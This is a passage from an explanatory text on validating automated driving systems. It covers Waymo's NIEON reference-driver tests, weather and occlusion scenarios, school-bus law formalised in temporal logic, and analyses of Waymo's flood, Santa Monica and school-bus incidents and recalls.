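The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to its end. A car that shoots out of a driveway has a short ramp-up time, so the model responds to it sooner than to one that creeps out. The fixed-delay driver takes the same time to respond to both. Waymo can make the model stricter by lowering the parameter a, and does so for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo then simulates the driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever works best, although a human would have to choose without knowing the outcome.

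*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo used the NIEON driver model before it removed the safety drivers in San Francisco and central Phoenix. All six authors worked at Waymo. The tests put the system in urgent situations that someone else had caused, such as a driver running a red light. NIEON is a demanding standard because, in reconstructions of real fatal crashes, it had prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when put in the responding driver's place.

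The team built the scenarios by combining types of road user, movements and road features, then discarding combinations that fell outside the ODD or could not lead to a conflict. They checked the remaining scenarios against crash databases and recordings of human driving. Many scenarios came from Waymo's earlier service in the suburbs of Phoenix, but the new areas had eight to nine times as many pedestrians. The team therefore added people breaking away from a crowd, scooter riders suddenly leaving a crosswalk, and a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked truck.

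They also made sure that the scenarios separated good driving from bad. They ran NIEON with several reaction times through each group of scenarios and compared how often it failed. If slower reactions made little difference, the group was too easy or too hard, and they added more scenarios.

The final set had over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest with a vehicle. The team sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. In every group, and across each of the two broader classes, the system had to match or beat NIEON on two counts:

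- **Collisions.** These included any contact, except while the tested car was stationary or when the impact was only to the rear of the car.
- **Serious injury events.** These were collisions in which the estimated chance of a serious injury reached 5% between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

The system met the criterion in 2022. Kusano and colleagues do not report how many collisions the system or NIEON had, so readers can't tell whether it beat NIEON by a wide margin or by a single run. Readers also can't derive a crash rate from the results, because the team did not weight scenarios by how often they occur.

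The paper gives more detail about gaps in the list. The team reviewed 419 collisions from simulations of what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. The scenario set did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of those, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way. The team added scenarios for the missing cases.

The NIEON reference driver is not a fixed standard, because its situation depends partly on how the tested system has been driving. In one result, a new software release braked earlier and harder for a certain type of crossing pedestrian, where the old release had passed close by. The new release had more simulated collisions, but measured against NIEON it was worse by only one. The system's earlier slowing had also changed when NIEON began its evasive action.

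These results describe software from four years ago, on streets with speed limits of up to 30 mph. Waymo's researchers have since developed NIEON into a more general account of surprise, in which a driver reacts when events differ from what they expected. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering that approach for future reference models. In Europe, the BERTHA project has built models meant to represent the variety of human drivers, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026).

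### Average, attentive or careful

The choice of reference driver can determine whether a system passes. Suppose a child steps into the road from between parked vans, 15 metres ahead, and every driver brakes at 7 m/s². The speeds and reaction times are illustrative.

| Driver | Speed | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 40 km/h | 1.5 s | Hits the child at 40 km/h |
| Attentive | 40 km/h | 1.0 s | Hits the child at 30 km/h |
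| Careful, slowed down for the vans | 30 km/h | 1.0 s | Stops 1.7 m short |
| Tested system | 40 km/h | 0.8 s | Hits the child at 22 km/h |

The system does better than the average and attentive drivers but worse than the careful driver. After one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo compared the car with an attentive driver.

If the pass mark is the average human driver, a fleet that meets it would not make the roads more dangerous, and crash statistics allow a direct comparison. But the average includes people who are drunk or texting. A family whose child was hit because the software missed an obvious danger would not accept the defence that many humans do the same. The average is also hard to apply to a single scenario. Real drivers' responses vary so much that the standard has to be a probability of crashing, and a single run can't show whether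 the software meets it.

Kusano and colleagues defend the attentive driver because people can reasonably expect anyone at the wheel to be alert and sober. Supporters of the careful driver reply that good drivers avoid many emergencies by slowing down before they arise. The anticipating model in Regulation No. 157 reflects this view. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) makes a similar distinction between the two words of the standard, defining "careful" as timely awareness of risk and "competent" as excellent driving ability. It also warns that an overly careful reference driver would make automated vehicles too conservative to be useful. For example, a car that slowed to walking pace beside every parked van would be very safe for children but would hold up traffic.

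The new UN rules require a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) quotes this phrase from the January draft. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats that driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it and could use a reference driver, rules about behaviour, or both, with no approach presumed better. Two companies could therefore meet the same legal standard with quite different pass marks.

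Testers can both require the system to do at least as well as the attentive driver from the moment the child appears and set a separate limit on its speed as it approaches the vans. The separate limit is necessary because, if the reference driver starts at the system's speed, the comparison won't show whether the system was already going too fast.

### From single runs to a verdict

A system must meet some requirements in every run. For instance, it must not drive through a red light, and it must avoid every crash covered by the binding cut-in rule. One violation fails the system, but the tester first has to check that the rule applied. If the other car's sideways movement was visible for only 0.5 seconds, the cut-in rule does not cover the run, so the run counts neither for nor against the system on that rule.

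A rule of this kind becomes harder to pass as the number of runs grows. A system that breaks it in one run out of 1,000 has a 90% chance of completing 100 independent runs without a violation, but less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000. A clean record therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of runs.

Other outcomes, such as hard braking or a collision in a nearly impossible situation, may happen occasionally even if the system drives well. For these the tester sets a maximum rate or compares the total with a reference driver's. How many runs it takes to establish a low rate is a question of statistics. Suppose a system and an attentive reference driver each complete the same 1,000 variants of a left turn:

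| | Reference driver avoids the crash | Reference driver crashes |
|---|---|---|
| System avoids the crash | 940 | 30 |
| System crashes | 20 | 10 |

The system has 30 crashes and the reference driver has 40, so the system passes on totals. But it crashed in 20 runs where the attentive reference driver would not have. The system would fail if it had to match the reference driver in every run. Kusano and colleagues consider that stricter standard impractical, partly because NIEON always gets the best of its three evasive actions. Engineers should still examine those 20 runs first, because they may share a fault that doesn't show in the totals.

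Chance also affects close results. When Waymo repeated its whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, a group's collision score usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group, which is five or six collisions in an average group of about 370 scenarios. A system that beats the reference driver by two collisions in such a group might lose to it if the test were repeated.

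Comparing results group by group prevents good performance with vehicles from making up for bad performance with pedestrians, but good results can still offset bad ones within a group. One of Waymo's groups combines left turns, right turns and straight crossings by other vehicles. Suppose the system has 12 collisions with left-turning vehicles against the reference driver's 8, and 5 with crossing vehicles against 15. The system would fail on left turns if they were a separate group, but it passes the combined group with 17 collisions against 23. The tester should therefore fix the groups, along with the thresholds and the number of runs, before seeing any results.

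## Testing for bad weather and blocked views

A fog bank and a parked van both hide part of the road, so a person may already be close when the car's sensors first detect them. Testers therefore have to check how the car drives before anyone appears, as well as how it brakes afterwards.

### How visibility limits speed

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v and its sensors cover a distance d of road ahead. It travels a distance vt during its reaction time t, and then needs another v²/2a to stop if it brakes steadily at a. It can stop for something standing in the road at distance d only if

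vt + v²/2a ≤ d

The highest speed that meets this condition is v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at. With 10 metres of visible road, the limits are:

| Road | Braking a | Reaction time t | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 7 m/s² | 0.5 s | 8.8 m/s (20 mph) |
| Dry | 7 m/s² | 1.5 s | 5.3 m/s (12 mph) |
| Wet | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 7.2 m/s (16 mph) |
| Wet | 4 m/s² | 1.5 s | 4.8 m/s (11 mph) |
| Packed snow | 2 m/s² | 0.5 s | 5.4 m/s (12 mph) |

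A reaction time of 0.5 seconds is plausible for software, and 1.5 seconds for an ordinary driver. With this difference, an automated car on a dry road can reasonably pass a parked van 8 mph faster than a careful human would. But on packed snow, the software has to drive as slowly as the human does on a dry road.

Bad weather can affect every term in the formula. Fog shortens d and a wet road lowers a. Noisy sensor data can lengthen t, because the software may need several camera frames to confirm that a grey shape is a person.

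The formula assumes that the object is stationary. Two cars approaching each other in fog must each be able to stop within half the visible distance, and a child can run out from behind a van at a distance much shorter than d.

### What weather does to the sensors and tyres

Rao and colleagues break weather down into separate phenomena, each with its own scenario properties and possible effects on an automated system. This is sensible because the sensors have different weaknesses:

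| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar | Tyre grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops on the lens blur the image, and spray hides vehicles | Drops cause false returns, and wet roads reflect pulses away | Loses a little range | Much lower, and almost none if the tyres ride up on the water |
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Range falls sharply | Almost unaffected | Slightly lower if the road is damp |
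| Snow | Flakes hide objects, and lying snow hides lane markings | Flakes cause false returns | Works through dry flakes, but wet snow on its cover can block it | Very low |
| Low sun | Glare wipes out part of the image | Some extra noise | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Standing water | Surface looks like a wet road or a mirror | Few pulses return from the surface | Little returns from the surface | Low, and deep water can lift the car |

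Radar works better in bad weather than other sensors, but its picture is much coarser than a camera's. In thick fog, radar may detect something 60 metres ahead without showing whether it is a stopped car or a metal sign.

### Simulating the weather

Fog is probably the easiest to simulate, because light fades through it in a regular way. Meteorologists commonly define visibility V as the distance at which only 5% of the light or contrast is left. An object at distance R keeps about e^(−3R/V) of its contrast. If V is 100 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 22%. A lidar pulse has to travel to the pedestrian and back, so only 5% of the light that would return in clear air comes back. A simulator has the distance to every object, so it can apply this formula to each pixel and pulse. The formula leaves out the patchiness of real fog and the glow around headlights.

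A simulator has to model rain in the air, on the sensors and on the road. Streaks in the air are easy to draw, but a drop on the lens can do more harm because it may hide a cyclist for several seconds. On the road, the tester has to reduce tyre grip as well as make the surface shine. If only the images change, the simulated car will brake from 50 km/h to a stop in 14 metres instead of the 24 it would need in the wet, and may pass a test that a real car would fail.

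Snow needs the same three changes, and it also builds up on the sensors during a trip. A 20-second test won't include this buildup unless the tester starts the run with the sensors partly covered. For glare, the simulator can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and place. Reproducing how a camera responds to light beyond its range is harder, and a simulator built from recordings cannot restore details that glare wiped out of those recordings.

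A puddle 2 centimetres deep can look the same as a flooded dip 60 centimetres deep, but the car should drive through the puddle and refuse to enter the dip. A tester can vary the depth while keeping the water's surface identical, then add clues to the depth one at a time, such as a submerged kerb, water halfway up another car's wheels, or a low point on the map.

To check simulated weather, a team can put a pedestrian dummy in a fog chamber or under a rain rig, record the distance at which the real system first detects it, and repeat the run in the simulator. Suppose the real system detects the dummy at 60 metres and the simulated one at 75 metres. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds on a wet road, the real system could safely drive at up to 72 km/h, but the simulated result would make 81 km/h appear safe.

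Simulator makers have published little evidence of this kind for fog, rain or floodwater, so tests in simulated weather are better for finding failures than for proving there are none.

### Noticing that conditions have left the design domain

Driving through weather that the ODD allows is a separate skill from noticing that the weather has gone beyond the ODD and then stopping somewhere safe. An accident in Texas showed that a system can be good at one and bad at the other.

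On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

In this case, the car detected the water but made the wrong decision. It slowed down, which is the right response to a wet road inside the ODD, but on this road it should have stopped. It would have passed separate tests of whether it detected the water and whether it slowed down.

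As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, records that the permanent remedy was still under development.

Restrictions like these work only if somebody knows about the risk in time. That was possible in San Antonio because two flash flood warnings were in effect that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. A month later, an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that such alerts are only one of its inputs (AJC, 2026). The company did not answer the newspaper's question about how a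 car would respond to flooding from another cause, such as a burst water main. By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in six American cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

Waymo reduced its fleet ahead of a storm in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November. It paused the service at about 11 a.m., but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars caused traffic jams. It is better for a car to stop than to drive into deep water, but stopping in the middle of a junction creates a new hazard.

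The choice of where to stop needs its own test. A passenger in Atlanta told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that her robotaxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church parking lot. A tester could reproduce this by giving the car a flooded place to stop nearby and a dry one further on.

A test of leaving the ODD should vary at least these things:

- **Warning.** Some floods should come with an official alert and others without one, including a burst main on a sunny day.
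- **Speed of change.** On a wet road with 50 metres of visibility, the limit is 65 km/h for a system that reacts in 0.5 seconds. A car travelling at 90 km/h needs about 3.5 seconds of gentle braking to get down to that speed, so fog that thickens faster will catch it going too fast.
- **Severity.** Some runs should stay just inside the ODD, where the car ought to keep driving.

Runs with harmless puddles matter because deep floods are rare. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 trips in the rain. On two of them the car reaches impassable water, and on each of the others it reaches one harmless puddle. A system that recognises every flood but also stops for 1% of harmless puddles would make two necessary stops and about ten needless ones. Some of the needless stops might block traffic or strand a passenger.

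A company can also avoid failing weather tests by excluding more weather from its ODD. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said that pausing service is the responsible choice in the short term, but that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather because everybody else does. A tester should therefore report the pass rate together with the number of hours a year that the ODD excludes.

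### Testing for people hidden by parked vehicles

An occlusion occurs when an object blocks the view, such as when a parked van hides a child. The main parameters of an occlusion test are the pedestrian's speed, the moment the pedestrian appears, and the side gap, which is the distance between the van and the side of the passing car.

Suppose the tested car is 2 metres wide and travelling at 8 m/s (18 mph). The pedestrian becomes visible at the edge of the van and crosses at a steady speed. The last column below gives the car's distance from her path when she becomes visible, for cases in which the car would hit her if it didn't brake.

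| Side gap | Pedestrian | Time in the car's path after appearing | Distances that lead to a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | Walks at 1.5 m/s | 0.7–2.0 s | 5–16 m |
| 1 m | Runs at 3 m/s | 0.3–1.0 s | 3–8 m |
| 2 m | Walks at 1.5 m/s | 1.3–2.7 s | 11–21 m |
| 2 m | Runs at 3 m/s | 0.7–1.3 s | 5–11 m |

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², the car needs 8.6 metres to stop. It can always stop for the walker if the side gap is 2 metres. For the runner with a gap of 1 metre, every dangerous distance is shorter than 8.6 metres. Braking may still delay the car long enough for her to get across, but at some moments no reaction can prevent a crash.

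The car can improve its chances only by doing something before she appears. It can slow down, or it can move sideways to widen the gap. If the runner is equally likely to appear at any moment, the same assumptions give these results:

| How the car approaches | Change in the chance of hitting her | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s, gap of 1 m | Baseline | 10–18 mph |
| 5 m/s, gap of 1 m | 12% lower | 3–11 mph |
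| 8 m/s, gap of 2 m | 33% lower | 5–15 mph |
| 5 m/s, gap of 2 m | 62% lower | Up to 9 mph |

Slowing down by itself prevents surprisingly few collisions here, because a slower car spends longer beside the van. Its main benefit is that the impacts are much gentler. A tester who only counted collisions would give the slower car little credit for this, so the score should include impact speed. (These figures leave out runs in which the child runs into the side of the car, which a full test should also count.)

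The pedestrian's trigger can also hide the benefit. If she always steps out when the car is 3 metres away, both the 8 m/s car and the 5 m/s car will hit her. The tester should instead spread her starting times evenly, whatever the car's position. The tester should also check that the van hides her, since the sensors in Waymo's track tests detected dummies through the gap under parked vehicles.

Many runs should have no pedestrian, so that the tester can measure the car's speed and side gap as it passes the van and see whether it is careful when nothing happens. It also helps to run the same street in pairs, with and without a clue such as an opening car door, a crossing guard or children on the pavement. A careful system would slow down for the clue and speed up again afterwards. A system that crawls past every parked vehicle at any hour will do well in the collision runs but badly in the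 pairs.

Any moving car carries some risk, because a child can run out directly in front of it, so the tester has to decide which behaviour is foreseeable on a given street. A running child is much more likely outside a school at half past eight in the morning than on an industrial estate at midnight, so the pass mark should depend on the place and time.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It turned left onto 24th Street, drove north with nobody inside, and collided with a student pedestrian. The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

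Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the Waymo car, went towards its front, and quickly crossed the street between her vehicle and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The car stopped almost at once. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

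The street was dry, the weather was clear, and Waymo reported that the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact.

Waymo stated in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo calculated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, which is a large difference for a child.

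Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the comparison starts too late. He says Waymo's model of a human covers only the reaction to a visible danger. The model leaves out whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously because children were likely to appear. Koopman told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adapted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. He also pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than older ones but much worse safety records.

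The table uses Waymo's two impact speeds to estimate how much slower the car would have needed to go. It assumes that the car reacted in 0.5 seconds, that the car and the modelled human both braked at 7 m/s², and that the girl stayed in the car's path. Under these assumptions, Waymo's figures imply that she appeared about 7.4 metres ahead and that the modelled human started braking about 0.3 seconds after the car did.

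| Speed when the child appears | Automated car | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her at 22 mph | Hits her at 25 mph |
| 20 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 20 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops | Hits her at 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops | Stops |

Waymo's claim holds at every speed in the table where a collision occurs, because the car always hits her more slowly than the human would. But Koopman's objection also holds, because a human driving at 13 mph would have stopped in time, and so would the automated car if it had kept to the 15 mph limit of the zone it had just left. On these assumptions, slowing by less than 1 mph would have been enough.

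Some of this is hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand exactly how slowly the car needed to go to avoid the girl. Had she appeared half a metre closer, that speed would have been lower. It is fairer to ask what speed suited that street at that hour. The car was 8 mph below the limit, either out of caution or because it had just turned a corner and left a slower zone and may still have been accelerating. The NTSB has not reported which. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, partly to show what the child was doing before she emerged.

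NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency's investigators are examining whether the car used appropriate caution, how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off time, and what the car did after the impact. They asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and groups of children, and requested video from 30 seconds before the collision. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but not the answers.

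The investigation was still open in late May, according to Claims Journal. NTSB had not announced a probable cause by early September.

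## Testing whether the system follows traffic rules

Most traffic offences, such as driving past a stopped school bus, usually cause no collision, so a test that counts only collisions would miss them. To detect them, a tester has to turn the law into conditions that a program can check at every moment of a run.

### From a statute to a program

Roughly, Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires a driver coming from either direction to stop before reaching a school bus that has stopped for children and has its red signals on. The driver may go again when the bus moves off, the bus driver waves the car on, or the red signals are turned off. On a divided road, drivers on the other side don't have to stop.

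A program needs each part of this as something that is either true or false at a given moment:

- **B:** a stopped school bus is ahead, on a road where the duty applies. For an oncoming car on the far side of a median, B is false.
- **S:** the red lights are flashing or the stop arm is out.
- **H:** the car is stationary.
- **P:** the car has drawn level with the bus or gone past it.
- **R:** the car is free to go, because the bus has moved off, its driver has waved the car on, or the signals are off.

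Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. In the formulas below, G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". W means "until", and also allows for the awaited event never happening. The Texas duty becomes a no-passing rule and a stay-stopped rule:

G((B ∧ S) → (¬P W R))

G((B ∧ S ∧ H) → (H W R))

Under the no-passing rule, a car with an active school bus ahead must not reach it until it is free to go. Under the stay-stopped rule, a car that has stopped for the bus must not move until then. A checking program applies both to the record of a run, such as this invented one:

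| Time | Bus signals | Car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | On | 40 m away at 30 km/h | Both rules satisfied |
| 8 s | On | Stationary, 8 m short of the bus | Both rules satisfied |
| 21 s | On | Moves off | Breaks the stay-stopped rule |
| 24 s | On | Draws level with the bus | Breaks the no-passing rule |
| 40 s | Off | Gone | |

If the tester had ended this run after 15 seconds, the car would have passed.

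Some versions of temporal logic also give a margin, which here could be the shortest distance between the car and the bus before the signals turn off. A search algorithm can then look for test variants with smaller and smaller margins. But after 15 seconds the margin is a comfortable 8 metres, which gives no sign that the car is about to set off.

The tester also has to settle points that the statute leaves open. A car that creeps forward half a metre has broken the stay-stopped rule as written, though few police officers would object. School bus lights flash, so a program that checks road footage frame by frame might mistake the dark moment between two flashes for the end of the stop. It could require two seconds of darkness before treating the stop as over. A car travelling at 40 km/h can't stop in time if the signals come on when it is 10 metres away. It needs about 14 metres, even with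 a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s². The tester should leave such runs out of the count or score them separately.

Here is a set of variants for the duty:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Bus signals | None; amber lights; red lights; red lights and stop arm |
| Car's approach | From behind; oncoming; from a side street |
| Road | Two lanes; four lanes without a median; divided |
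| State law for oncoming cars on four undivided lanes | Must stop; need not stop |
| How long the signals stay on after the car stops | 5 seconds; 30 seconds; 2 minutes |
| Other drivers | None; they wait; they drive past the bus |
| Vehicle behind the car | None; another car; an ambulance |
| Children | None in view; boarding; one crossing late |
| View of the signals | Clear; partly hidden; low sun behind them |
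| Answer from remote assistance, if the car asks | Correct; wrong; none |

These values give 52,488 combinations, although many are redundant. The runs without signals matter because a system that stopped for every parked yellow bus would otherwise get a perfect score. Scoring the runs with amber lights depends on how a violation is defined. In Texas, the duty to stop begins with the red signals, but in its investigation of Waymo, NHTSA also counts passing a bus that is only starting to extend its stop arm (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

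### Vague, varying and conflicting laws

Many traffic laws are harder to translate. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for state laws, forbids following another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent". FHWA's *Chapter 5. Use Cases*, from a Federal Highway Administration project to supply traffic laws as data, notes that an officer could pull over an automated car if its following distance seemed too short for the conditions. A tester could borrow a number, such as the 1.6-second gap that UN Regulation No. 157 sets at 60 km/h, but it wouldn't bind an American court. It is safer to fail clearly short gaps, such as 0.3 seconds at motorway speed, pass clearly long ones, such as 3 seconds, and report the runs in between without a verdict.

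Laws also differ between states. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that every state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus on a two-lane road without a median, but that the rules vary for four-lane roads and roads with medians. On a street with two lanes each way and no median, an oncoming driver has to stop in Texas but not in California. FHWA observes that the manoeuvres hardly vary between states, and that most of the differences are in the limits on them. A tester can therefore use one scenario and make the state's law a parameter.

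The car needs the same information. In his UCLA master's thesis, *Adapting the California Vehicle Code into a Machine-Readable Database*, Huffman (2023) warns that a system trained on driving from many places may turn right on red where a city forbids it. It may also copy the mistakes of the human drivers it was trained on, and it won't adapt to a change in the law until someone retrains or corrects it. He built a database that the software can query while driving. Each entry lists conditions, such as the car's speed and the speed limit, and returns whether the action is legal. If a condition is unknown, the database can return several answers. For instance, if the car can't tell whether a road is divided, the database might return that passing is legal in one case and illegal in the other. The format suits a speed limit better than a school bus stop, because a car that looks up only its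 present situation has no record of what it stopped for. Somebody would have to add the reason for the stop as a further condition.

Two clear laws can also conflict. If an ambulance comes up behind a car that has stopped for a school bus, the driver must both make way and stay stopped. A formal system can handle this by ranking the rules, so that the car breaks the lower-ranked one when it can't obey both. The checking program needs the same ranking, or it will report a violation whatever the car does. Waymo's software had a conflict of this kind in autumn 2025.

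### Atlanta, Austin and the first recall

School buses had been on Waymo's published list of competencies since 2017. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

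Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing the buses 19 times between 19 August and 14 November, according to Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025). In several clips the cars slow down or stop, then roll past while the bus's lights are still flashing. In one case a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused to suspend service but issued a recall.

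NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December, explains the fault. An older feature of the software was meant to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo dates the fault to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the system could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature then overrode the requirement to stay stopped, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo's repair made the requirement to stay stopped take precedence over the feature.

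Waymo's August software release reached most of its fleet in mid-September. In October, its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the fault. The company repaired all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before the recall. It linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Philip Koopman asks whether the violations were old behaviour that Waymo had missed or new behaviour that its validation had failed to catch. The recall report describes a new fault, but at least some of the early violations seem to have had another cause. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that Austin's count starts in the first week of classes, in August. That was weeks before the release reached most cars. Atlanta's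 schools, which had counted nine violations by January 2026, told Blad that theirs began in May 2025.

The violations also continued after the repair. Austin reported five in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, but those cars may not yet have received the update. That would not explain a violation on 1 December, which the district described to Reuters in a story carried by Carrier Management (2025). On 19 December a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane as a child was about to cross to a waiting bus. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

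### The wrong answer of 12 January

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later cases. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

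A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, so a pass mark based on how people usually drive would have been no use on that street.

The trade magazine School Bus Fleet headlined its story *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the NTSB has not determined a cause. The agent's answer was certainly wrong, but nobody has reported what the agent could see, for how long, or how clear the picture was. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the other cars' behaviour prompted the question, but the NTSB gives the order of events without saying that one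 caused the other.

The software was also partly at fault. It had enough evidence of a school bus to stop, but it let a one-word answer from the agent in Michigan override that evidence while two stop arms were in front of it. A more cautious system might have asked a second agent, or refused to move while its own cameras still detected an extended arm. The car would sometimes wait needlessly when the cameras were wrong, but waiting too long behind a school bus does much less harm than leaving too early.

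### What a simulation could have caught

Waymo could probably have found the August fault in simulation by rerunning old recordings of school bus stops with the new software and checking the result against the stay-stopped rule. Log replay would probably have been enough, because a bus that is loading children stands still whatever the tested car does.

Reproducing the fault in a test would have taken a few thousand recordings of encounters with school buses. Waymo told a local television station in January that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they met 3,000 a week during the roughly nine weeks when the faulty release was in wide use, the 12 citations amount to one for every 2,250 encounters. At that rate, about 6,750 recordings, or a little over two weeks' worth, would have given a 95% chance of reproducing the fault at least once. Most violations probably didn't lead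 to a citation, so fewer recordings would likely have been enough. Each recording would have had to run until the bus retracted its arm. The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the repair but doesn't describe it or say how the August release was tested.

The failure of 12 January is different because it involved a remote agent's mistake. A simulation of the software alone has no remote agent, and the car will pass if the simulator always supplies the right answer. A test that supplies a wrong "No" and checks whether the car still waits would have exposed the weakness in the design, but it can't measure how often agents make that mistake. To measure that, a company has to show real agents recorded or simulated camera views, at the pace of a working shift, and count their errors. If the cars asked about one school bus in 100, and the agents got one answer in 100 wrong, then at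 5,000 encounters a week a car would receive a wrong answer about once every two weeks.

Waymo's statements about its own tests mostly concern perception. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* says the company worked with the Austin district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions, and reported "material improvement" since its software update. Collecting this data is sensible if the cars have trouble recognising some buses' lights, as the question on East Oltorf Street suggests, but it wouldn't have helped with the August fault, in which the cars had recognised the bus and stopped.

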